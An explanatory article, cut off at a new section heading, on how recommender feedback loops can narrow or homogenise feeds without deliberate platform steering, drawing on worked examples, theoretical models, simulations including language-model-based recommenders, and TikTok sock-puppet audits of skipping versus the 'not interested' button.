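# Feedback Loops and Deliberate Steering in Recommender Systems: How to Tell Them Apart

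## What is a recommender feedback loop, and what would count as steering?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will do with each. Examples include the systems behind the YouTube homepage, the For You feeds of TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), and the suggestions on Netflix, Spotify and Amazon. These systems learn from engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as watching, liking, replying or sharing that they treat as a sign of interest. People can only engage with what they see, so the system's past choices shape the data it uses to make later ones. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. It can fill a feed with one kind of content even though nobody at the platform chose that content. Platforms also deliberately raise or lower the exposure of some content, and users have little way to tell from the feed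 whether a feedback loop or a deliberate decision produced it.

Someone who lingers on a few sad videos on TikTok can find the feed full of them a week later. Francis, an 18-year-old student in the Philippines, told Amnesty International about watching one relatable sad video, after which "suddenly my whole 'For You' Page is sad". In 2021 the Wall Street Journal got a similar result with an automated account. 9to5Mac reported that after 224 videos, or about 36 minutes of watching, 93 percent of the videos in the feed were about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that a bot does not behave like a real user.

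*TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports a Washington Post analysis of viewing histories from nearly 900 American users. Undoing the effect of one fully watched video took an average of 2.2 skips for mental health videos, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics. TikTok called the Post's method incomplete. Stevie Chancellor, who studies AI and its risks at the University of Minnesota, suggested that people who watch mental health videos may stay longer or spend more later, or that the effect may be "completely unintentional". Even the commercial explanation requires only a system that rewards time spent, not anyone who wants users to be sad.

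### From millions of videos to one screen

Platforms' recommenders run different code but have much the same design. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs that design from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and identifies four stages.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. This usually happens once for all users. TikTok also keeps some permitted videos out of the For You feed, including everything posted by users under 16.

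Next, the system makes a quick, rough selection of candidates for the user. Thorburn and colleagues put the typical number at around 500. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the path of a post through the code that X released in 2025, and they report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that X gathers about 1,700. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and the system selects these candidates for their similarity to things the user engaged with before.

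Ranking does most of the work. For every candidate, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, share it, comment on it, and so on. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + … + policy term

The policy term is the part of the score that the platform sets by rule instead of predicting it from behaviour, such as a penalty for suspected clickbait or a bonus for a certain class of author. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces an illustrative set of weights from Thorburn and colleagues: 1 for a like, 10 for a share, 4 for expected viewing time, and minus 10 for clickbait. Suppose the model predicts a 30 percent chance of a like, a 3 percent chance of a share and 0.2 minutes of viewing for a cat video. It scores 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.4. A sad video with a 10 percent chance of a like,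 a 1 percent chance of a share and 0.6 minutes of viewing scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.6. The user is three times as likely to like the cat video, but the sad video ranks higher because this user spends longer watching sad videos. If a classifier then gives the sad video a 20 percent chance of being clickbait, the policy term subtracts 2.0, which lowers its score to 0.6 and puts it below the cat video.

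The last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole, because ranking scores each item separately. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts by the same author, and TikTok replaces videos that are too similar, for instance because they share a sound. How well these checks reduce monotony depends on what they compare. A rule about authors, for example, doesn't prevent a run of sad videos by different people.

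User behaviour feeds back into this pipeline by a fast route and a slow one. The fast route uses the person's own history. X (2026) describes a ranking model that takes a person's recent likes, replies and shares as its input, and the search for posts by strangers uses the same history. A few pauses on sad videos can therefore change the next batch without any retraining. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes the slow route, in which the reactions of all users become training data for later versions of the model. On both routes, the system records how people respond to what it showed them and gets no direct information about their interest in anything else, so once cats have dropped out of a feed, the user has no chance to show that cats would still be welcome. X relies heavily on this kind of data. The company reports that it removed every hand-built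 feature and most of the rules of thumb from the system, and left the model to work out relevance from engagement history.

### What a pause tells the system

An explicit signal is an action the user takes to express a view, such as a like, a follow, or a tap on "not interested". An implicit signal is a by-product of using the app, such as how long a video stayed on the screen, whether it played to the end, or how soon the user swiped past it. The viewer in the opening case may have sent only implicit signals.

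Platforms rely on implicit signals for reasons unrelated to sadness. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) recount in *Agentic AI* that by the early 2010s researchers had concluded that these signals are far more plentiful than ratings, avoid the ambiguity of rating scales, and record what people do instead of what they say. But a pause can mean delight, worry or morbid curiosity, or just that someone left their phone on the table.

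Researchers have measured how far people's behaviour can stray from what they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study in which 715 X users completed a survey of their personal values. The researchers compared the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds, and found that X's system was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. They attribute this to people engaging with things that anger them. Brown makes the related philosophical point that behaviour shows what people want in the moment but can miss what they want on reflection. For example, someone may watch every sad video to the end and sincerely wish to stop.

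Explicit refusals do affect recommendations. X's model predicts how likely a user is to block, mute or report, and gives those predictions negative weights. But users rarely refuse anything explicitly, compared with the hours of watching that the system records. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder and found that TikTok kept showing her videos about her own symptoms, told the Post that clicking "not interested" no longer seemed to work.

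### Narrow feeds and similar feeds

Here, narrowing means a fall over time in the variety of what one user is shown, and homogenisation means that different users come to see or choose the same items. Either can happen without the other. If one person's feed shrinks to sad videos and a neighbour's to football, both feeds have narrowed, but the two people now have less in common. If everyone receives the same broad mix of fifty hit songs, their selections are alike, though none need have narrowed over time. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) cites a 2014 field study by Hosanagar and colleagues in which personalisation made people's consumption more similar. That result is in tension with the popular view that personalisation isolates users from one another, but it provides little evidence about whether any single user's feed lost variety.

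Popular accounts use three terms. A filter bubble is a personalised selection of information that leaves out what the system predicts the user will not want. An echo chamber is a group or setting where people mostly hear views they already hold. A rabbit hole is a path from a casual first look to more and more material on one theme, often increasingly extreme. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, collected rival definitions of the filter bubble alone and found that researchers use the same name for different measurements, so their results cannot be compared.

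One proposal is to study the loop through three quantities: what users engage with, what they are shown, and what they think. Engagement changes what users are shown, which may change what they think, which affects what they engage with next. The algorithm controls only the step from engagement to recommendation, while the other two depend on psychology and the rest of a person's life. The loop eventually settles into a stable mix of content, called convergence, because a diversity rule limits how narrow the mix can get, or because people have limited time and also listen to their friends. Where the loop settles, and how narrow the mix is, depends on details that can be modeled mathematically.

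### Four ways to arrive at a narrow feed

*Unintended convergence* is the simplest explanation for the sad feed. When a user pauses on a sad video, the system predicts longer viewing times for similar videos and shows more of them, which gives the user more occasions to pause. This can happen without any engineer having thought about sadness. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses the term "emergence" for effects like this that arise from design and user behaviour together. He compares them to traffic, where a new road can slow down the whole network even though nobody intended it to.

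*Narrowing knowingly left in place* has the same mechanism as unintended convergence, but someone at the platform knows about it and lets it continue. For example, staff might discover that a small share of feeds collapse onto one theme, test a stricter diversity rule, see viewing time fall, and leave the rule switched off. The resulting feeds would look exactly like those of unintended convergence, so only internal records or testimony could distinguish the two. Evidence from outside the company is weak. TikTok's similarity check shows that the company recognises repetition as a problem, and the Post reported that a TikTok menu for adjusting 12 topics does not include mental health, but neither fact shows that anyone at TikTok looked at narrow, sad feeds and accepted them.

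In *learned steering*, the algorithm influences users' preferences because doing so raises its score, though no one asked it to. Suppose training rewards total viewing over several months, and new users who see sad videos in their first week happen to watch more later. The system could learn to show sad videos to people who had never paused on one. It would then be helping to create a taste, rather than following one the user had already shown, as in ordinary convergence. Stray and colleagues note that this has happened in simulations, so it is possible, but that doesn't establish whether it happens on real platforms.

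*Deliberate steering* is a choice by people at a platform to raise or lower the exposure of particular content, sources or views. For example, Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by numbers someone had set by hand, 4 for viewers who followed them and 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 release.

The definition of steering is necessarily broad. It covers spam filters and TikTok's rule that feeds must include creators from the viewer's region, which the company describes on the same page where it lists "content neutrality" among its aims. Every large platform therefore steers in some respects, mostly in ways that few users would object to. The useful question is whether a choice about the specific content involved explains the pattern being investigated.

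Often a feed is only partly the result of steering. Suppose a platform boosts videos by counsellors during a mental health awareness month. Our viewer pauses on one, and the system responds by recommending more sad videos, which lead to more pauses. By the end of the month sad videos fill most of the feed, and a manager who sees the figures decides to wait. If the model has also learned that such viewers stay longer, all four causes have shaped the same feed. The outcome can't usefully be divided into four percentages, because the causes depend on each other. The loop might never have started without the boost, which on its own would have added only a handful of videos. We can instead ask a counterfactual question: what would this person have seen had one factor been different and all else the same?

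### Is choosing engagement already steering?

Some critics would object that the distinction is too lenient on platforms, because choosing engagement as the goal is itself a decision. Gamba and colleagues describe the choice of metric as "a political choice embedded in a loss function", which is the formula that training tries to minimise. Their example is YouTube, which moved from clicks to viewing time around 2011 and 2012. YouTube may have switched because clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, because longer sessions sell more advertising, or for both reasons, but in each case people at the company chose the metric.

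Li and Gao distinguish predicting how users will react, which they argue is forecasting, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is "a judgment made by the platform". Platforms consider more than engagement in that judgment. Contributors to Lawfare, several of whom work on policy at Instagram, point out that ranking also draws on how recent and relevant a post is and on surveys of users.

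So the platform chooses the goal and is responsible for it, but that is different from choosing which content wins. A company that rewards viewing time has not chosen sad videos over cat videos, and would presumably be just as happy if the cat videos had held people longer. A rough test for steering is whether the platform would have minded if other content had come out on top under the same rules. By this test, setting a weight can be steering. Li and Gao report that X's published weight for a predicted reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0 in August 2026. The cut was deliberate steering if X made it to get quarrelsome posts out of people's feeds, but it was a measurement correction if X made it because replies turned out to be a poor guide to what users enjoy. The published weight would be 5.0 in both cases, so readers can't tell from the number alone which it was.

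## How can a feed narrow when nobody intends it?

Suppose a feed has only two topics, sad videos and cat videos. The viewer engages with 60 percent of the sad videos shown and 50 percent of the cat videos. The platform starts with an even mix, and after each round it sets the next mix in proportion to the engagement each topic received in that round.

If the first round has 100 videos, the 50 sad ones get 30 engagements and the 50 cat ones get 25. The next mix is therefore 30 to 25, or about 55 percent sad. In the second round the viewer still slightly prefers sad videos, and now there are also more of them to engage with, so their lead grows again. The odds of A, meaning the number of sad videos for every cat video, grow by 60/50 = 1.2 each round:

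odds of A after n rounds = 1.2ⁿ

After 10 rounds the odds are 6.2 to 1, so about 86 percent of the feed is sad videos. After 20 rounds they are 38 to 1, or 97 percent. The viewer's tastes haven't changed, and this person would still engage with half of the cat videos, but the feed now shows very few of them.

The feed narrows because the platform counts engagements without adjusting for how often it showed each topic. If it divided engagements by showings, it would get 60 percent and 50 percent in every round, and the mix would stay at 55 to 45. Many real systems predict engagement per showing, but they then put the highest prediction first instead of dividing the feed in proportion to the predictions. In this example, that would fill the feed with sad videos once the platform had learned the two rates.

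The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items in order to learn about them, whether or not the system expects them to do well. Say the platform always splits 20 percent of the feed evenly between the topics and lets engagement decide the other 80 percent. The share of sad videos, a, stops moving when

a = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.5(1 − a))

which gives a ≈ 0.66. The loop now converges on a mix that is two-thirds sad. This has a price, because the viewer engages with about 57 of every 100 videos, compared with 60 in a feed of nothing but sad ones. A team that watched only that number would see exploration as a loss of about 6 percent.

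How fast the feed narrows also depends on how much of the user's history the platform counts. The table gives the percentage of sad videos in the feed under three rules.

| Rounds completed | Last round only | Last round only, with 20% split evenly | All past rounds, counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 54 | 55 |
| 5 | 71 | 62 | 60 |
| 10 | 86 | 65 | 63 |
| 20 | 97 | 66 | 66 |

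After 20 rounds, the platform with the long memory has the same mix as the one that explores, but its feed is still narrowing toward 100 percent. It would need more than 100,000 rounds to reach 90 percent. A system that ranks mainly on recent behaviour, as X's does, is closer to the case where the feed narrows quickly.

A viewer who liked both topics equally could also end up with a narrow feed by chance. With only ten videos a round, one topic will sometimes get more engagement than the other, and the next mix will favour it. Under the last-round rule, a single round in which no cat video gets any engagement removes cat videos from the feed permanently.

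### When the user's taste moves too

In the example only the exposure changes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked what happens if watching something also changes how much a person likes it. They give the user a number μₜ(a) for every item a at time t, which is large when the user is interested and negative when the user dislikes the item. An "item" can also be a whole category, such as sad videos. They then measure how far the user's interests have moved from where they began:

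‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = the square root of the sum, over all items, of (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))²

The loop is degenerate if this distance has no upper limit. In weak degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any given bound but may shrink again afterwards. In strong degeneracy, it grows towards infinity, so it eventually stays above any given bound.

This drift could come from how the user responds to what appears and from how the system chooses what appears. To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues first imagine a system that shows the same item forever. Such a system makes no choices, so any change in interest comes from the user's response. They call this self-reinforcing interest an "echo chamber" and the system's limited selection a "filter bubble", a clearer distinction than most people make between the terms.

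Under their first theorem, an item the system keeps showing produces weak degeneracy if there is some level of interest above which another showing always has a chance of raising interest, and below which it always has a chance of lowering it. The theorem also requires a technical continuity condition. The second theorem gives strong degeneracy under two more conditions. No single showing may change interest by more than a fixed amount, and the average change must be upwards by at least some minimum once interest is high enough, and downwards by at least some minimum once it is low enough.

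Jiang and colleagues call these conditions mild. That is fair for weak degeneracy, but only because weak degeneracy doesn't amount to much. A user whose interest rose or fell at the toss of a coin would qualify, and such a user returns to the starting point again and again. The conditions for strong degeneracy ask for more, since they rule out anyone who gets bored. The paper's simplest model makes this plain:

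μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k no matter how often the item appears. For example, it settles at 2 when k = −0.1 and b = 0.2. So whether sad videos can take over someone's taste depends on the sign of k, and the researchers acknowledge that platforms don't normally know k.

The system can speed up or slow down the drift. In a simulation comparing designs, a user chose among 100 items, shown five at a time, for 5,000 steps. Each click slightly shifted the user's interest in an item, and showing the item without a click shifted it the other way. Two standard learning methods, which both try unfamiliar items as well as proven ones, soon showed almost only the same five items. An "oracle" that had access to the user's exact interests and always showed the top five caused faster drift than either method. Drift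 was fastest when the system was given the items that would hook the user soonest, though whether a real algorithm could discover such items is a separate question. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift, but did not prevent it.

This result shows that exploration has limits. In the two-topic example, a fixed amount of exploration holds the feed at 66 percent because the viewer's taste doesn't change. If each showing strengthens the taste, exploration only delays the narrowing. Adding a little random noise to the oracle even sped up the drift, because the noise brought up items that strengthened the user's interest faster than the original top five did. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

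The only sure protection is to show each item only a finite number of times. This is impossible with a fixed pool, since at least one item must be shown infinitely often if recommendations continue forever. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend continuous random exploration and a candidate pool that grows at least in proportion to time. In their simulations, slower growth was enough to stop the drift under random recommendations and nearly enough under one of the learning methods. The other learning method needed growth in proportion to time, and the two all-knowing systems kept drifting at every rate tested.

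A video platform's constant supply of uploads doesn't satisfy this requirement if the user is interested in a category rather than in single videos. In that case, a thousand new sad videos don't help, because the user needs new topics.

The theory has had little testing against data. When the researchers applied it to MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings in which earlier work had found narrowing, the result depended on which measure they used as a proxy for interest.

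### How matrix factorisation amplifies a preference

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this account leaves out how a recommender picks items. The account also assumes that a user's reaction to one item gives no information about their reaction to the next, although most recommenders work by guessing from similar items. They analyse matrix factorisation, a common technique.

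The technique starts from a large table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Most cells are empty because each user has seen only a small part of the catalogue. To fill the gaps, the system describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, which it adjusts until they reproduce the recorded reactions. It scores a pair by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each list has two numbers, which happen to track sadness and animals. A user with (0.8, 0.2) and a video with (0.5, 0.5) get a score of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns 0.5 into a predicted 62 percent chance that the user will like the video.

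The system then picks the next item at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called β controls how strong this preference is. When β is near zero, every item has a similar chance, and when β is very large, the system always picks the top-scoring item. After each reaction, the system adjusts the user's numbers but not the item's.

The model's key assumption is that users like an item more than the system predicts when its score is positive, and less when its score is negative. The gap is widest for moderate scores and fades for strong ones, where the user has already made up their mind. With the medium sensitivity used in most of the simulations, the video with a predicted chance of 62 percent has a true chance of about 79 percent. The system raises the score to correct its underestimate, but the true chance then rises above the new prediction, and the cycle repeats.

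Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary along every dimension the system uses, the feedback loop can stop changing a user's preferences only when the user has none, meaning the numbers that represent them are all zero. For any other user, the overall size of these numbers grows with every step. If the item features are also uncorrelated, every score moves further from zero without changing sign, so mild likes and dislikes become strong ones. The researchers leave open how quickly this happens.

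In the proof, matrix factorisation amplifies preferences only because the user's preferences are always slightly stronger than the system predicts, and the system keeps adjusting its scores to match. If the user's true chance of liking each item equalled the predicted one, the expected correction would be zero and the scores would stay where they were.

The simulations exposed this user to films from MovieLens, songs from a Yahoo dataset, and 100,000 artificial items. In every case, the user's chance of liking an item moved towards either 0 or 1. Recommendations became concentrated on the items that had matched the user best at the start, and this happened sooner when β was higher.

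In one set of runs, which is close to the case of the sad feed, the researchers made a "problematic" type of content very rare and simulated users who initially leaned towards it. The probability of showing it kept rising even when it made up only 0.1 percent of the catalogue. The recommendations moved towards it step by step through ordinary items that resembled it. A platform could therefore remove most of the material on a theme and still deliver the rest to the people most drawn to it.

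Updating the user's numbers more slowly reduced the effect in simulation. The researchers tested a blunter method on Facebook's real video recommender. They selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up more than 25 percent of viewing, on average, for a week, and multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The trial compared treatment and control groups for three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group. Treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent.

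The trial shows that a platform can find the affected users with a simple count and can act on that count without reducing engagement. It doesn't test the theory, because a tenfold penalty would cut exposure whatever had caused it. The penalty is an example of deliberate steering to counter the likely result of a feedback loop.

### Many users, one system

So far we have considered a feed with a single user, but real systems learn from all their users at once, so the loop can also make people more like each other. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences never changed. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user consumed one item, chosen based on both their own judgement and the item's place in the recommended list.

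The researchers compared four ordinary kinds of recommender, which ranked items by popularity, matched item attributes to the user, followed the user's social contacts, or used matrix factorisation. They also included a random recommender and an ideal one that knew exactly how much each user would benefit from each item, which they call utility.

They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two people have both consumed by the number that either has consumed. If each has consumed ten items and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. As the baseline, they used each user's index with their closest match under the ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat.

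When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back to the ideal level. When the recommenders retrained after every round on data shaped by their own recommendations, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching rise in utility. Users with lower utility tended to have become most like their neighbours. Preferences were fixed, so converging tastes caused none of this. Comparing single and repeated training comes close to isolating the loop, although the two versions also differed in how long users went without recommendations at the start (50 rounds in one and 10 in the other).

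Chaney and colleagues also tested a preliminary correction, reweighting the training data to account for the influence of past recommendations, much as the platform in the two-topic example could divide engagement by showings. Similarity fell and utility rose, so the excess similarity was not necessary for good recommendations, at least in this simulation.

The evidence is less settled on whether the loop also narrows what each person consumes. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) presents a simulation in which each user chose increasingly similar items over time, even without a recommender. Recommendations made each person's consumption more varied than it would otherwise have been, but made different people's consumption more alike.

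This combination, in which individuals gain variety as the group loses it, is called the diversity paradox. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) re-examined it with the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. For two simulated years, each person picked as many items a day as they had in reality. The adoption rate set how often the pick came from the recommender's top 20. Otherwise people chose for themselves from a pool that was 40 percent generally popular items, 40 percent their own past favourites and 20 percent things they had never tried. Each run used one of eight recommenders, which was retrained at intervals on the choices people had made.

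The Gini coefficient measured variety. It is 0 if someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 if a few items dominate. At the end of the two years, individuals spread their consumption more evenly across items when adoption was higher, slightly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But purchases across all Amazon customers together usually became more concentrated as adoption rose. Under one recommender, the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption of that recommender went from 20 to 80 percent, coffee purchases rose 36 percent and electrical outlet purchases fell 86 percent.

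When the researchers followed individuals over time, however, they found that each person's consumption became steadily less even from month to month at every adoption rate. With higher adoption, people started with more variety, but it then declined in much the same way as everyone else's. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual variety is illusory.

That conclusion needs care, because simulated people narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, when they never took a recommendation. The recommender therefore can't be the main cause of the decline in this model. A likelier cause is the rule for independent choices, which keeps offering people their own past favourites. The measure may add to the effect, because it covers only items a person has already consumed. Someone who alternated between two artists would count as perfectly varied, and a short history in which most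 items occur once looks even until repeats build up.

Variety did not last in this simulation, but on Last.fm, heavy users of recommendations still finished with more even consumption than people who ignored them. The recommender therefore seems to have helped variety a little, and a decline in someone's variety does not prove that the recommender caused it.

### Recommenders that use language models

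The systems in these studies mostly score items from a fixed list. Some newer ones, called generative recommenders, work more like chatbots. They give each item a code and write out the code of the item they predict, one symbol at a time. The early symbols tend to stand for broad areas and the later ones for finer distinctions.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative recommenders with two conventional ones over 15 simulated cycles. The simulated users were also language models, about 4,900 for office products and 19,400 for toys, and each had a profile built from a real Amazon customer's history. In each cycle, every user picked one of the five products it was shown, and then every recommender retrained.

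The range of product categories in each user's recommendations shrank in nearly every case, generally faster with the conventional systems. On office products, the average overlap between two users' lists, again on the Jaccard index, ended at 0.22 and 0.14 for the conventional recommenders and at 0.11 and 0.06 for the generative ones. The results for toys were less clear, because one generative system had the lowest overlap (0.01) and the other had the highest (0.06). All four systems concentrated their recommendations on fewer products as the cycles went on.

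The codes show where the generative systems lost variety. In one system, the ten most common first symbols rose from 27 percent of office product recommendations at the start to 87 percent at the end, while the last symbols stayed much more varied. A user of such a system might see many different products, nearly all from the same few broad groups. Larger models lost less variety. On toys, a version with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) still used 129 of 256 possible first symbols after 15 cycles, compared with 63 for a version with half a billion.

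Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so these comparisons are fairly rough. A difference as small as 0.05 versus 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied recommenders that use a language model for part of the work, such as writing user profiles, adding artificial training data or choosing the items. Using data on films, books and local businesses, they fed the recommendations back into the training data over five periods, as if users had consumed every one.

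This setup introduces errors that don't come from users' behaviour. In the film data, the model that wrote the profiles gave 93 percent of users the wrong occupation, often labelling them film critics, an occupation the dataset doesn't contain. The systems that relied on profiles or artificial data favoured popular items more than real users had. This bias persisted, and across the systems as a whole it grew from the first period to the last.

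In the system where the model chose films itself, the internal descriptions of users split into two groups, and the distance between the groups grew from 3.73 to 9.29 over the five periods. A conventional recommender showed little or no such split under the same treatment. Yet the two groups had nearly identical tastes in genres and received similarly popular films. The researchers tentatively suggest that the system had begun to rely on its own earlier output. For 86 to 92 percent of users, the item in the viewing history that received most of the model's attention was one the system had put there.

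When real choices replaced half of the recommended items, that figure fell to between 45 and 65 percent. Recall, the share of the films a user went on to watch that the system recommended, then rose by 24 percent over the five periods. Without real choices, it had fallen by as much as 6 percent. Real choices seem to serve part of the purpose of exploration in the two-topic example, because they bring in information that the system did not generate.

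The growing split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Park and colleagues grouped users by their final positions and then traced them backwards, which makes the groups more likely to appear to have moved apart. They applied the same procedure to the conventional recommender, so the difference between the two systems is stronger evidence than the distances themselves. They also describe the fully automated loop as a stress test, since no real audience accepts every recommendation.

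### How much rests on the imagined user

*Multiversal Simulacra* (2021), a paper on simulation as a research method, notes that simulations let researchers build "a wide range of assumptions" into how users respond. That freedom also makes the results hard to apply to a real platform. Almost any recommender will lead to extremes if the simulated user's taste grows with exposure, but the same recommender may be harmless if that taste fades with repetition. In the model by Aridor and colleagues, people narrow the range of what they consume on their own, and recommendations broaden it.

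Users' initial opinions can affect whether a feed polarises them. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated users whose opinions shifted as they watched a feed modelled on TikTok's. A population that began with mostly neutral opinions was more likely to polarise, while one that was already polarised did not become more so. Adding viral content, which the system recommends because it is popular with other users, reduced polarisation. Giving everyone some of the same material can therefore help in a simulation of opinions, although in most simulations of shopping, popularity does harm by pulling everyone towards the same few products.

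Language models can simulate users whose behaviour would otherwise have to be written by hand. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) traces the approach to RecAgent, a 2023 program, and judges that early attempts to reproduce filter bubbles with it and similar programs lacked depth. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) argues for the method on the grounds that language models can identify a person's current interests accurately enough to stand in for a user. That may be true, but it needs checking. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated shoppers against real behaviour on the same data, and they warn against reading the size of their effects as an estimate of real-world effects. They also ran the shoppers on a setting that removes randomness, so a shopper shown the same five products would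 always make the same choice, whereas real people are less consistent.

Several of the simulations assume that users can't leave, an assumption that gets little attention. Chaney and colleagues' users must consume one item every round, and Yang and colleagues' shoppers must pick one of five products even if all five are dull. Barlacchi and colleagues, and Park and colleagues, fix each person's activity at its historical level. A real viewer who tires of sad videos can close the app, and a platform that loses enough viewers this way has a reason to change course. Simulations that don't let users leave may therefore overstate how far a feedback loop can go. But a viewer who leaves provides no more data, so the platform may never learn that the sad videos drove them away.

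The simulations do show that a feed can narrow without steering. Anyone can read all the rules of these models, and in the basic runs no rule favours a particular topic, yet feeds still narrow or users become more alike. One such example is enough to refute the argument that a feed so one-sided must be somebody's decision, even if the simulated users are unrealistic, as long as their behaviour is possible.

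Simulations can't show that a particular feed on a particular platform came about this way, because deliberate steering can produce the same feed. In the two-topic example, suppose a second viewer likes sad videos and cat videos equally and engages with 50 percent of each, but someone at the platform has decided to promote sad videos and multiplies their engagement count by 1.2 before setting each new mix. The odds of a sad video again grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, so the feed is 86 percent sad after 10 rounds and 97 percent after 20. This is exactly the path the first viewer's feed followed without steering. The difference is visible only in the platform's own records, where the first viewer engages with 60 percent of the sad videos and the second with 50 percent.

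## How narrow do real feeds become, and can users undo it?

Researchers outside a platform can't read its records, so they study how its feed responds to test accounts, also called sock puppets, which follow a script for what to watch and skip. But two accounts soon build up different histories, so when their feeds differ, it is hard to tell which action caused the difference.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, got around this on TikTok's mobile app by cloning accounts. They trained one account, then gave several new accounts the same record of videos watched and skipped. When they tested this method, four copies of a cooking account received about as many cooking videos as the original did, and far more than three accounts with no history. The researchers then made the copies behave differently. Because the copies share a past, any later difference between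 their feeds comes from their later behavior or from chance.

To train an account, the script searched for a topic, played 25 of the results, and went through 200 videos in the For You feed. It played videos on the topic to the end and skipped the rest within two seconds. A second, untrained account skipped everything. Cooking made up 44.5 percent of the trained account's feed and 8.5 percent of the untrained account's. Sports betting also reached 44.5 percent and fitness reached 38 percent, compared with 1.5 percent each in an untrained feed.

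The cooking figures are probably too low, because the language model that sorted the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a validation test. Correcting for its errors would put the trained account's share slightly above half. Even so, a viewer who had a single interest and rejected everything else got a feed in which nearly half the videos were about other things.

### Skipping a topic or refusing it

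For the next test, Kaplan and colleagues made six copies of a cooking account and ran each through another 200 videos. Two copies kept watching cooking videos, which made up 30.5 percent of their feeds. Two skipped them, and the share was 16 percent. The last two pressed "not interested" on every cooking video, and the share was 4.75 percent, statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history.

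The fair baseline for the last two figures is the 30.5 percent seen by the copies that kept watching, not the 44.5 percent from training. The cloning method could not copy the 25 videos watched through search, which may be why those copies saw less cooking than the trained account had. Compared with them, skipping cut the share of cooking videos by nearly half, and the button cut it by 84 percent. The script also played each cooking video before pressing the button, so the button outweighed a signal that normally counts as interest.

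The button's advantage was less consistent in a larger set of 15 runs, five for each topic. The button reduced the amount of content on the topic significantly more than skipping did in three cooking runs, three fitness runs and four betting runs. There was no clear difference in the other five.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the topic would return, which they call a relapse. In each run, one account kept skipping or refusing the topic for another 200 videos, while its twin went back to watching it. They counted a relapse if the twin saw significantly more videos on the topic than the account that kept rejecting it.

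| Topic | Share of untrained feed | Share of trained feed | Returned after skipping | Returned after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A feed could count as having returned without going all the way back to where it had been, and smaller changes were recorded as no return. If the account that kept refusing saw 10 cooking videos out of 200, its twin had to see about 25 for the difference to count, so 20 would not have been enough, even though it is double.

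Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reports that rejected topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the "Not Interested" button. But the accounts in the experiment also started playing the videos to the end again, so it doesn't show what happens when someone presses the button for a while and then just swipes past whatever is left.

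Betting videos returned less often than fitness videos, although both were equally rare in an untrained feed. TikTok regulates gambling content more closely, which could explain the gap, but with five runs per topic it could also be chance.

### Fifteen days of cooking and politics

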